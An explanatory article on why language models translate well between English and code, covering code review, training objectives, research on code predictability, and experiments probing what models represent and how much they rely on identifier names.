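# How language models translate between code and natural language, and the limits of human review of generated programs

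## Programs, descriptions and code review

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn a request in plain English into a working program and describe in English what an existing program does. Software companies now rely heavily on them to write code. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, the model wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase (its shared body of code) as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts only code that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

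Why do language models translate so well between English and code, when most of their training consists of predicting text? And how can anyone tell that a long program is correct, when a model can write it faster than a person can read it? Both questions depend on a few ideas from everyday programming, which one small program can introduce.

### A small program

Source code is text that a programmer writes and a computer carries out. It uses a programming language, such as Python, whose grammar is strict enough for a computer to interpret unambiguously.

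Suppose a shop keeps its sales as a list with one row per transaction. Each row holds the customer's name, an amount of money, and a mark that says whether the transaction was a refund. Refunds have negative amounts. The shop's manager asks for the following: "Return each customer's average order value, leaving out refunds." That sentence is a *description*, meaning a natural-language text that says what a program does or should do. Here is a Python program for it:

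```python
def average_order_value(orders):
    """Return each customer's average order value, leaving out refunds."""
    totals = {}
    counts = {}
    for order in orders:
        if order["is_refund"]:
            continue  # skip refund rows
        customer = order["customer"]
        totals[customer] = totals.get(customer, 0) + order["amount"]
        counts[customer] = counts.get(customer, 0) + 1
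    averages = {}
    for customer in totals:
        averages[customer] = totals[customer] / counts[customer]
    return averages
```

Line 1 begins a *function*, a named piece of program that takes an input and returns a result. This function is called `average_order_value`, and inside it the list of sales is called `orders`. Line 2 is a *docstring*, a short description placed directly below the function's header. Python stores the docstring for people to read but does not run it as code. Lines 3 and 4 create two empty tables, one for the sum of each customer's orders and one for the number of orders.

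Line 5 starts a loop, in which the computer carries out the indented lines below once for each row in the list. Line 6 checks whether the row is marked as a refund. If it is, `continue` on line 7 makes the computer skip lines 8 to 10 and go to the next row. The words after the `#` sign are a *comment*, a note to human readers that Python ignores.

For each of the other rows, line 8 reads the customer's name. Line 9 fetches that customer's total so far, or 0 if there is none yet, and adds the amount of this order. Line 10 adds one to the customer's count in the same way. After the loop, line 11 creates a third table, and lines 12 and 13 fill it by dividing each customer's total by that customer's count. Line 14 returns the finished table to the code that called the function.

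Some of the words in the program are part of Python (`def`, `for`, `if`, `return`). Others are *identifiers*, names that the programmer made up, such as `average_order_value`, `totals`, `counts` and `customer`. The words in quotation marks, such as `"is_refund"`, are labels in the shop's data, and the program has to match them letter for letter.

### A test

Programmers seldom trust a function because it reads well. They write a *test*, a second small program that runs the first one on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer worked out beforehand:

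```python
def test_average_order_value():
    orders = [
        {"customer": "Ana", "amount": 40, "is_refund": False},
        {"customer": "Ana", "amount": 60, "is_refund": False},
        {"customer": "Ana", "amount": -60, "is_refund": True},
        {"customer": "Ben", "amount": 25, "is_refund": False},
    ]
    assert average_order_value(orders) == {"Ana": 50, "Ben": 25}
```

The test supplies four rows. After the first, Ana's total is 40 and her count is 1; after the second, they are 100 and 2. The third row is a refund, so the function skips it. The fourth gives Ben a total of 25 and a count of 1. Dividing each total by its count gives 50 for Ana and 25 for Ben. `assert` makes Python stop with an error if the comparison after it is false. Here the comparison is true, so the test passes.

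### Text and behaviour

A program's *behaviour* is what it outputs and what it changes for every possible input. For an empty list, the refund program returns an empty table. If a row has no refund mark, the program halts with an error. Both are part of its behaviour, although no line of the program refers to either case and the test covers neither.

Text and behaviour can come apart in both directions. Replace `average_order_value` with `f`, `totals` with `a`, `counts` with `b`, and carry on until every identifier is a single letter. Delete the docstring and the comment as well. The result looks nothing like the original and is miserable to read, yet for any list of sales it computes the same averages. (The test would have to call the function by its new name.)

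Adding the word `not` to line 6 of the original function, so that it reads `if not order["is_refund"]:`, makes the function skip ordinary orders and average the refunds. On the four test rows, it returns −60 for Ana and nothing for Ben, so the test fails. A person skimming the code might not notice the error because almost everything else is unchanged. The function's name still refers to order values, and the docstring still states, now falsely, that refunds are excluded. Python does not check docstrings against the code they describe.

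A reader who wants to know what a program does can't take its identifiers, comments and docstring at face value. They are evidence of what somebody meant the program to do, but only the instructions determine what it does.

A *specification* states what the program must do and is the standard for judging that behaviour. The manager's sentence is a specification in ordinary language. A specification can also be written in logic, as a *formal specification*, which a machine can work with directly. The test is narrower because it defines the right answer for only one list of four rows.

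### What a reviewer decides

Most professional software is kept in a codebase that many people share, and programmers do not usually edit the shared version directly. A programmer changes a separate copy and then opens a *pull request*, which is a proposal to bring the changes into the shared codebase. The other programmers see which lines the proposal adds and removes, along with a written description of its purpose. Often the project's tests run automatically, and the results appear with the proposal. A reviewer then asks for changes or approves the proposal. Bringing an approved change into the shared codebase is called merging.

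Google's *Code Review Developer Guide* defines a code review as a process in which someone other than the author examines the code. Lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology describe code review as a best practice almost everywhere in industry. They quote Amanda Camp, a Google engineer, as saying that at least one other person must review all the code anyone submits at Google.

A reviewer has to judge more than whether the program runs. Google's *What to look for in a code review* puts overall design first. The reviewer considers whether the pieces of the change work together sensibly, and whether the change belongs in this codebase or in a library, a collection of code that many programs can reuse. Next, the reviewer considers whether the change does what its developer intended, and whether that behavior would be good for the users, who include the programmers who will later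 have to build on the code.

For the refund program, a reviewer might first ask whether the shop's software already has a function that computes averages. The reviewer would then read the fourteen lines, work out what they do, and compare that with the manager's sentence. The passing test helps, but the reviewer should also ask whether 50 and 25 are the right answers, since the programmer who wrote the function probably wrote the test too.

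Approval does not certify that a program is free of faults. Google tells reviewers to favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, "even if the CL isn't perfect" (quoted in Willison, 2019; a CL, or changelist, is Google's name for a change under review). Google's customary mark of approval is LGTM, which stands for "Looks Good to Me", as *Notes for Google's Code Review best practice doc* explains. The phrase fairly describes what a reviewer can usually offer, which is the considered opinion of someone who has read the change.

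Such an opinion can be mistaken in two ways. A *wrong approval* is the acceptance of an incorrect program, such as the version of the refund program with the stray `not` in line 6. It puts a faulty program into use with a second person's endorsement. A *false alarm* is the report of a defect that isn't there, such as the objection that line 9 will break on a customer's first order because no total exists yet. The 0 in that line covers this case, so the objection wastes some of the author's time.

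Review also takes time, which matters more as people and models write code faster. Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company. In data from 718 firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that one effect of AI coding agents was longer review times.

### How a language model produces code

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its developers collect an enormous amount of text, including source code, and split it into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. During training, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which (using natural logarithms) is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when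 *p* is 0.01. The training procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. For instance, given the refund program up to `totals[customer] / counts[`, a well-trained model assigns nearly all the probability to `customer`. To generate text, a computer picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. After this first stage of training, developers train the model further on sample requests with good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. For code, they can also run the programs the model generates and reward the model for those that pass tests.

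A language model translates in both directions by continuing the text it is given. If a user supplies the manager's sentence, the model continues with the fourteen lines of Python. If the user instead supplies those lines and asks what they do, the model continues with something like the manager's sentence. Programmers use such descriptions to understand code that someone else wrote, or to draft docstrings. For the shop's manager, who may not read Python at all, a description from the model could be the only way to find out what the generated program does.

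In the first stage of training, the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the next token. It has no term for whether a program works or whether a docstring correctly describes its function. If the model learns about either at this stage, it does so because that knowledge makes the next token easier to predict.

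## How training teaches models to connect code with language

Learning how English corresponds to code helps a model a good deal in predicting public code. Programmers write repetitively, name things in English, and often leave explanations next to their programs.

### Code is easier to predict than prose

*Cross-entropy* measures how predictable a text is for a given model. It is the penalty −log *p* from training, averaged over the *n* tokens of a text that the model did not train on:

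*H* = −(1/*n*) × Σ log₂ *p*(*a*ᵢ | *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *a*ᵢ is the *i*-th token, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits per token. A result of 1 bit corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and 8 bits to that of a choice among 256 equally likely tokens.

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) measured the cross-entropy of ten Java projects and two standard collections of English text. The researchers used *n-gram models*, which are far simpler than today's models and work by counting. To estimate how likely a token is after three others, an n-gram model divides the number of times all four occur in a row in the training text by the number of times the first three do. (A correction called smoothing covers sequences that never occurred.) The researchers trained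 on 90% of the lines, tested on the other 10%, and averaged the results over ten such splits. The cross-entropy of English was about 10 bits when the model used only the frequencies of single tokens, and just under 8 with longer contexts. Java's was much lower, under 2 bits in some cases. The paper's journal version mentions similar results for Python.

The team stripped out comments before measuring, so the regularity lies in the code itself. Some of it is specific to each project. A model trained on one of the ten Java projects always predicted unseen lines from that project better than it predicted code from the other nine. All ten use the same grammar, so grammar can't be the whole explanation. Programmers on a project also share a vocabulary and habits.

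Code is more repetitive than English, but a good part of the gap seems to come from grammar and from comparing technical writing with literature. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the raw gap at roughly 2 to 5 bits across several programming and natural languages, and a difference of 3 bits means one-eighth as many effective choices per token. In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) deleted keywords, operators and punctuation from code, deleted the corresponding small words from English, and compared what remained. In another experiment, they gave the model the grammatical structure of both languages so that it didn't have to predict it. Java remained more repetitive than English in both experiments. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, also removed the syntax tokens, and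 found code only slightly more predictable than English. They also objected to the English text used for comparison, because one of the usual collections runs from Saint Augustine to Oscar Wilde, which makes almost anything else look repetitive. They found that English discussions on the programming site Stack Overflow were about as repetitive as code, and Casalnuovo and colleagues had already found code-like repetition in legal and technical English.

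Neural models show the same pattern. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code and found the penalty generally lower than for English, although the comparison is loose because each kind of text had its own test set. One of their larger models, with 2.27 billion parameters, reached an average penalty of 0.254 on a company's production code. On the natural-log scale, that corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 0.78. Repetitive text also contains less that is new, so models need more of it. With a fixed computing budget, a model trained on 150 tokens of code per parameter did better than one trained on 20, the ratio an established rule recommends for English.

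This explains why a model can produce fluent code, but not why the code should relate to what a user asked for. Hindle's models were trained on code without any comments or user requests.

### One text with two audiences

Part of the connection between code and English is in the programs themselves. Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, describe code as two channels in one text. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer does. The natural-language channel, which consists mainly of identifiers and comments, explains the program to people, and the computer ignores it. Programmers read both channels. Someone who sees a call to a function named `quicksort` will usually trust the name instead of tracing the algorithm.

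The theory's main claim is that the channels constrain each other. A programmer could write a huge number of different texts that produce the same behaviour, but programmers choose from a small set of conventional ones because they expect colleagues to read the result. Certain names therefore go with certain constructions. In the refund program, a reader who has seen `totals` and `counts` can guess that a division is coming. Conversely, code that divides a sum by a count probably belongs to a function with "average" or "mean" in its name. A model that learns such regularities to predict tokens has begun to connect English words with operations.

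Casalnuovo and colleagues hypothesise that the interplay between code's two audiences is what makes code so predictable. Model builders can put this hypothesis to use. By 2017, when *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the field, researchers had already built many statistical models around the patterns in code. *NatGen* (2022) used the two channels in a training exercise. It rewrote functions in awkward ways that left their behaviour unchanged, then trained a model to restore the kind of code a person would write. To do that well, the model has to recognise the same behaviour in two different texts.

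The natural language in source code is overwhelmingly English. According to Cohere Labs' *Language, Decoded*, 94% of the comments in The Stack, a large public collection of source code, are in English. The same project gave a small multilingual model further training on Python files with keywords, identifiers, comments and text strings translated into Urdu. On a test of sorting texts by topic, with instructions in Urdu, the model scored 15.5% when only the benchmark's exact answers counted, but 51.8% when answers in Urdu also counted. A model trained on files with only the keywords translated scored 63.2% under the strict rule. The switch to answering in Urdu therefore seems to have come from the translated names, comments and strings. However, none of the tests involved programming, and the project's machine translations were sometimes faulty.

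Names matter for training because they appear in nearly every line of code. How heavily models rely on them when interpreting a program is a separate question.

### Code that comes with a description

Besides names, public code contains whole sentences about what it does. Docstrings are the most convenient kind because they sit next to the function they describe. The *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019) released about 6 million functions in six programming languages, 2 million of them with text drawn from their documentation. According to *GenCodeSearchNet* (2023), the dataset excluded functions of fewer than three lines, documentation of fewer than three tokens, and near-duplicates. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) found docstrings on about 40% of 2.58 million functions in NASA's public code, with 52% for Python and only 16% for Matlab.

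CodeSearchNet is tiny for a training dataset. Raihan, Newman and Zampieri (2024), in *Code LLMs*, list it at 3.6 gigabytes, compared with 3.1 terabytes in 30 programming languages for the first version of The Stack. A model trained on whole files from The Stack doesn't need matched pairs of code and descriptions, because the descriptions already appear alongside the code.

Code and language also appear together wherever programmers explain their work. When programmers save a change to a codebase, they write a *commit message* describing what it does. In an *issue*, a user reports a problem that a later change fixes. *Notebooks* alternate paragraphs of prose with short pieces of runnable code. On question sites, people ask in English and get code back, or paste in code and get an explanation. Luo and colleagues note that models for code train mostly on data from GitHub, the largest host of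 public code, along with question sites and similar parts of the web.

Plain next-token prediction turns such text into translation practice. Suppose a description *d* comes first and the code *c* follows. The total penalty for the passage splits into two parts:

−log *P*(*d*, *c*) = −log *P*(*d*) − log *P*(*c* | *d*)

The first part of the training loss penalises errors in predicting the description. The second penalises errors in predicting the code given the description, which is the same loss an engineer would minimise to train an English-to-Python translator on matched pairs. No one has to label the data or tell the model that the task is translation.

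In the refund program, a model that has read only `for order in orders:` has no particular reason to expect a check for refunds on the next line, because most loops over orders don't contain one. As an illustration, it might give the tokens of that check a combined probability of 0.02, for a penalty of 3.9. If the model can use the words "leaving out refunds" in the docstring, the probability might rise to 0.5 and the penalty fall to 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters in whatever direction produces that drop. The next file may contain "skip cancelled bookings" or "ignore blank lines", and over millions of files, the adjustments that last are those that help the model use the meaning of a description to predict the code below it.

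If the code comes first, the split is −log *P*(*c*) − log *P*(*d* | *c*), and the second term trains the model to describe code. In Python, the docstring comes before the function body, so a model reading from top to bottom has to predict the docstring from little more than the function's header, and then the body from the docstring. This is good practice for writing programs but not for summarising them. The model has to practise summarising on text where the explanation follows the code, such as answers on question sites or notebook paragraphs that discuss the code above them.

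If a programmer changed a function but forgot to update its docstring, the model trains on the mismatched pair as it would on any other. It learns how descriptions and programs usually go together in public code, including the common ways they disagree.

### Translation without pairs

Matched examples are much scarcer between two programming languages, since few people have a reason to write the same program in two languages. TransCoder, a system that Rozière, Lachaux and colleagues at Facebook described in 2020, learned to translate between C++, Java and Python without matched examples, in three stages of training.

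First, the team hid random tokens in code from all three languages and trained a single model to fill them in. The languages share many tokens, including digits, operators, keywords such as `for` and `if`, and the English names that programmers choose. These tokens help the model represent similar code in similar ways, whatever the language.

In the second stage, the model learned to restore functions after tokens had been deleted, hidden and reordered. A marker specified the output language. This training taught the model to produce valid code in each language even from faulty input.

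The last stage was *back-translation*, a technique from machine translation between human languages. The model translates a real Java function, *j*, into Python, and at first the result, *p̂*, is poor. The training procedure then uses *p̂* as the input and *j* as the correct output, and adjusts the model to lower −log *P*(*j* | *p̂*). This works because the errors are all in the input, so the model learns to produce code that a person wrote. The same procedure runs at the same time in the other direction, starting from real Python. As each direction improves, it supplies cleaner inputs for training the other.

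Back-translation alone doesn't guarantee correct translations. A model could change every plus to a minus when translating Java to Python, then reverse the change when translating back, recovering each function perfectly even though every translation was wrong. The anchors from the first two stages make this unlikely because the model already represents `+` similarly in both languages. On functions from a programming-tutorial site, TransCoder's first attempt gave the right outputs about 81% of the time from Java to C++, but only about 25% from Python to Java. Java requires programmers to declare each variable's type and Python does not, so translating from Python to Java requires inferring the types.

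Pairs help, though they are not strictly necessary. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) assembled 900 billion tokens of programs in seven languages, with Python versions matched to versions in the other six, and added 100 billion tokens of English. They trained some models with each program next to its translation and others with the programs in random order. For the test, annotators rewrote 50 Python files by hand in the other six languages.

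Models trained on the paired order predicted correct translations better than those trained on the shuffled order, even between languages they had never seen side by side, such as Java and Go. Yang and colleagues suggest that these models use Python as an implicit bridge. Models trained on the shuffled order could also translate, but they made more errors. The shuffled collection still contained every program's counterparts, which weakens the evidence that models can learn to translate without pairs. The experiment isolates the effect of placing those counterparts together.

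The benefit carried over only partly to writing programs from descriptions. On a benchmark of such tasks in several programming languages, the paired order raised the average score of 7-billion-parameter models from 32.5% to 33.8%. The Java score rose from 14.6% to 32.3%, while the Python score fell from 34.2% to 26.2%.

TransCoder and Yang's models translate from one programming language to another. Python shares operators, digits and many names with Java, but little with English beyond its identifiers and comments. The case that models can learn to connect code with English from unpaired text therefore rests on an analogy with translation between programming languages.

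### Rewards for programs that work

Next-token prediction scores a program one token at a time. A stray `not` in the refund program is one token among well over a hundred, and its penalty may be no greater than that for an unusual variable name, even though only the `not` makes the result wrong. Reinforcement learning, which developers apply after the first stage of training, can score the program as a whole.

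In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for the same request, say eight. A computer runs each program against the same tests and gives a reward of 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise. If three programs pass, the average reward is 0.375, so each passing program scores 0.625 above average and each failing program 0.375 below. Training then makes the tokens in the passing programs more likely and those in the failing programs less likely, in proportion to these differences.

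The reward depends on whether the program passes tests of what the request asked for, though a wrong program can still pass them. Within that limit, the training directly teaches models to turn descriptions into behaviour. The gains are well established. For instance, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning significantly improved its models on difficult programming problems.

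The method works only if the first stage of training has produced a model that writes correct programs at least occasionally. If all eight programs fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that request.

Rewarding a model for describing code correctly is harder, because a computer cannot run a description. One old substitute is to compare the model's description with one a programmer wrote and count the words and phrases they share. This method can score a false description above a correct one. If the programmer's docstring is "Return each customer's average order value, leaving out refunds", the false description "Return each customer's average order value, including refunds" shares seven of its eight words with it, while the correct description "Computes the mean purchase per client, ignoring returned items" shares none. Raihan and colleagues list results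 by a measure of this type for several early models that wrote documentation for CodeSearchNet functions. The scores range from about 17 to 20 out of 100, but readers cannot tell from them how much of the shortfall comes from errors and how much from different wording.

People can rate descriptions instead, but they are slow and must understand the code to do it properly. A second model can rate the descriptions faster, but it may misread the program in the same way as the first.

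A more promising candidate is the *round-trip test*. One model describes a program, another writes a new program from the description alone, and a computer checks whether the two programs behave the same. This would bring running code back into the reward, but it could also reward two kinds of bad description. A description that spells out the program line by line would pass every time and be useless to the shop's manager. An incomplete description might also pass if the second model guessed the missing part correctly. A workable version would at least have to penalise length and hide the program's original names from the second model. Even then, it would favour descriptions that suit a model, which may not suit a person.

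### Changing the mix of code and English

The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Rewarding programs that pass tests demonstrably improves them, and placing translations side by side demonstrably helps with translation between programming languages. The arithmetic of the penalty implies that docstrings likewise help with translation between English and code, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Predictability and the two channels plausibly contribute too, but their effects are harder to measure because any ordinary collection of code supplies both at once. Researchers can, however, change how much code a model sees.

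Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained small models of 374 million parameters on mixtures of English web text and code from GitHub. In one series, they held the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the English with code. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of English and added up to an equal amount of code. They trained every mixture five times from different random starting points. Earlier comparisons had mostly used existing models, which differed in many ways besides the amount of code in their training data.

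The result most relevant to translation comes from a task in which the model turns an English sentence into a logical expression. "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes, roughly, *eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake(on = bed))*. After some training on this task, the models were tested on sentences that put familiar phrases in new positions. On the simpler of two notations, the trend line for accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points between no code and all code in the first series, and by a similar amount in the second. The models had become better at working out who did what to what, not merely at closing brackets. Petty and colleagues found that the share of outputs with balanced brackets hardly changed in most cases.

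More code also helped with multiple-choice arithmetic, although when code replaced English in the training data, the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code. Models trained on more code did worse at rewriting English sentences in the passive voice, at general knowledge, and at working out what a speaker implied. Code therefore seems to help when the answer has a formal structure, rather than improving language ability in general. Turning a request into a program is a task of that kind, but the inference that code helps there is indirect, because Petty and colleagues left out all tasks that involved code.

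Luo and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, adding English to code. They repeated their 117 training runs with the same amounts of code, adding enough English to make up 30% of the text, and then 70%. For a very small model of about 32 million parameters, the 30% mixture improved the prediction of code until the model had seen nearly 300 tokens of code per parameter. At 940 million parameters, the models trained on code alone were better throughout. English prose appears to do little for the prediction of code once a model is reasonably large and has enough code to learn from. But Luo and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted code in existing files, and a model could do very well on that measure without being able to understand the manager's request.

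Neither study separates the descriptions from the code they describe. Petty and colleagues left comments and docstrings in their code, and they speculate that pairing a block of code with a description may be important even for tasks unrelated to programming. One could test this the way Yang and colleagues tested translations, by training two models on the same files, one with every docstring in place and the other with the docstrings shuffled among the functions. Both would be trained on the same English and the same code, so if the first wrote better programs from requests, the pairing would be the reason.

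## What models represent, and how far they rely on names

A model could turn requests into working programs in two ways. It might form an internal representation of what the program should do and generate code from that. Or it might rely on learned word associations, such as that "average" in a request tends to go with a division in the code, without representing what the division computes. Describing code raises the same question, since a model can write a plausible description of a function from the name `average_order_value` alone.

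A model may well do some of both. To find out how much of each, researchers have examined the numbers that models compute internally and removed the names from programs to see how much worse the models perform.

### A shared space for English and code

A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of several thousand numbers that the model computes from the layer below. Only the last layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, so earlier layers can hold information in different forms.

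*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inputs with similar meanings end up close together in a model's middle layers, whether they are in English, Chinese, arithmetic or code. On this view, the early layers convert every kind of input into one shared space, and the last layers convert the result into the kind of text that has to come next. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from the different senses.

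The researchers measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two hidden states *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A single cosine is hard to interpret, so Wu and colleagues take the cosine between an English sentence and its Chinese translation and subtract the average cosine between sentences that don't match. Across 5,260 sentence pairs, translations were closer than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. Likewise, "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value.

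They report no such comparison for code. The obvious pairs would be functions and their specifications, but Wu and colleagues found the match between the two often too abstract and inexact to produce similar hidden states. This is a real gap, because a program and its description are exactly the pair in question here. The evidence for code rests instead on a second method, the *logit lens*:

*p* = softmax(*O h*)

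Here *h* is a hidden state, and *O* is a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying them gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A model normally performs this step only after its last layer. The logit lens applies it to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which token that state most resembles.

Wu and colleagues applied the lens to Meta's Llama-2 as it processed Python. On average across 6,923 commas in lists such as `[1.0, 2.0,`, the middle layers gave the word "and" a higher probability than the token that followed, and the correct token overtook it only in the final layers. Python has a keyword `and`, but it can't come directly after a comma, so the word makes sense there only as English. Function calls gave a similar result. In `range(0, 10)`, for example, 0 is the start of the range and 10 is its end. Across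 540 values in calls to various functions, the early and middle layers were closer to the name of the value's role, such as "start", than to the value itself.

The team also tried to change what the model wrote. In 159 calls to `range` that had only an end value, they added the numbers for "start" to the hidden state at the opening parenthesis and subtracted those for "end". When they made this change at the strength that worked best, Llama-2 wrote a call with an explicit start, `range(0, …)`, in 67% of cases. The shared representation therefore affects the output, at least for this function. However, "start" and "end" are also common programming words, so the experiment can't separate the concept of starting from the word programmers usually use for it.

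*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same lens to two other Llama models as they translated between seven programming languages. English words appeared most often in the middle layers, ahead of the keywords of any programming language. When one model translated a loop from Java to Rust, whose range operator is two dots, the middle layers yielded "interval", "range" and "until", none of which is a keyword in either language. Some of the evidence for English is ambiguous, because words like `if`, `for` and `return` count as both English and code.

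The same team looked at individual *neurons*, small units within a layer that each output one number. They recorded how often each neuron was active on text in English and in eleven languages used for code. For each language, they picked about 400 neurons whose activity was concentrated on one or two languages, set their outputs to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted text in every language. They struggled to find neurons that mattered only to C# or only to Java, because each shared so much with the other languages. Switching off the English neurons did little harm to the prediction of code, but it is hard to do this without harming the prediction of other human languages such as French. Code and English seem to share a good deal in the middle layers, but code depends less on neurons specific to English than French does.

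If English is a natural halfway point between two programming languages, writing out the English might help a model translate between them. Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explain-then-Translate* with GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded. The model translated Python programs into 18 other languages, either directly or after first explaining the program in words. One program searched for the largest divisor of a number *n*, starting from *n* − 1. The direct translation into R started from *n* and so always returned *n*. When the model explained the program first, it stated where the search began, and its translation was correct.

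Explaining the code before translating it raised the share of translations that passed their tests by an average of 11.5% in relative terms. Most of the gain came in less common languages. For Racket, a short explanation raised the share from 31.3% to 41.3%, while for JavaScript it made no real difference. The average gain shrank to 1.1% when the prompt already contained four worked examples of translation, which gave much the same help as an English explanation.

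### Reading a program's state out of a model

A representation of a program's meaning should include what happens when the program runs. Researchers look for this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact about a program from a model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds on new programs, the fact is recoverable from those states.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) studies a model trained on programs that contain no names to rely on. The programs are written in Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. They use five commands, which move the robot, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, with no loops or conditions, and ran each on five grids. They then trained a small model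 on text that gave the grids before and after, followed by the program. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

The training text never showed the intermediate grids. Yet as the model wrote a program, probes could partly recover from its hidden states the robot's position and direction after each command, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The best probe scored an average of 82.3% across these three facts. During the second half of training, probe scores rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

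Jin and Rinard tested whether the hidden states hold more than a list of the commands so far, since a probe could work out the robot's position from such a list. They gave the commands new meanings, so that `turnRight`, for instance, moved the robot forward, then recalculated where the robot would have gone and trained new probes on the same hidden states. If those states held only a list, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. The best one scored 76.1%, down from 82.3%, and a simpler kind of probe fell from 79.1% to 66.7%, so the hidden states hold more than a list. But a probe that reaches 76.1% on invented meanings is clearly doing much of the computation itself.

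In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied real programs, which are far messier than Karel's. They used a classification from the psychology of programming that sorts variables by how their values change. A *gatherer* accumulates values, as each customer's total does in the refund program. A *most-wanted holder* keeps the best value found so far. The team automatically labelled variables in 126,926 files of public code and trained probes on five models of 2 to 12 billion parameters.

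Given a random variable with a certain role and a random one without it, the probes ranked the two correctly about 91% of the time. Replacing the variable's own name with a neutral one, while leaving the other names and the comments in place, lowered that rate by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on the subset tested, so the variable's name was not the main clue. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, report a similar result for data types, such as number or text. They found a type representation common to Java and Python that partly survives renaming.

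The probes performed less well when Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a simple method that uses only character sequences. But in yes-or-no classification, they still assigned the old role to roughly 70% of the edited variables.

Even a perfect probe can't establish that a model uses the information the probe reads. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that recovering an answer from a hidden state doesn't show that the model's remaining layers can decode it. Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening, as Wu and colleagues did with `range`. Vasson and colleagues removed the numbers associated with a variable's role while models were solving programming problems. In the largest model they tried, the role disappeared from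 the program in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Across the models, removing these numbers did not clearly produce more working programs with a changed role than random interference did. There is therefore good evidence that information about variable roles is present, but little that models use it in a specific way.

### Taking the names away

Experiments on names avoid this difficulty because they measure what a model produces. Here is the refund program with single-letter identifiers and without its docstring and comment:

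```python
def f(c):
    a = {}
    b = {}
    for d in c:
        if d["is_refund"]:
            continue
        e = d["customer"]
        a[e] = a.get(e, 0) + d["amount"]
        b[e] = b.get(e, 0) + 1
    g = {}
    for e in a:
        g[e] = a[e] / b[e]
    return g
```

A reader can still recover most of the manager's request, because the labels in quotation marks had to stay. Suppose the data had used `"r"`, `"s"` and `"t"` instead. A careful reader could still work out from the arithmetic and the control flow that the function skips the marked rows, groups the others by one field, and returns the average of another field for each group. But nothing would indicate that the rows are sales, the groups customers and the marked rows refunds, because that information was only in the names. When a model does worse without names, it may have understood the code less well, or the code may no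 longer contain the answer.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, remove as much as they can of code's natural-language channel. They replaced the identifiers in two collections of Python programs without changing the programs' behaviour. ClassEval contains realistic classes, which are bundles of related functions and data. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems. Four models summarised the programs with and without their original names, and GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference. The scores are out of 100:

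| Model | ClassEval classes, original names | ClassEval classes, names replaced | LiveCodeBench, original names | LiveCodeBench, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

On ClassEval, every model lost at least 11 points, though GPT-4o's result may be less reliable because the model graded its own summaries as well as the others'. The changes on LiveCodeBench were small. Contest programmers mostly use one- or two-letter names anyway, and the algorithms are often familiar enough to recognise from their structure.

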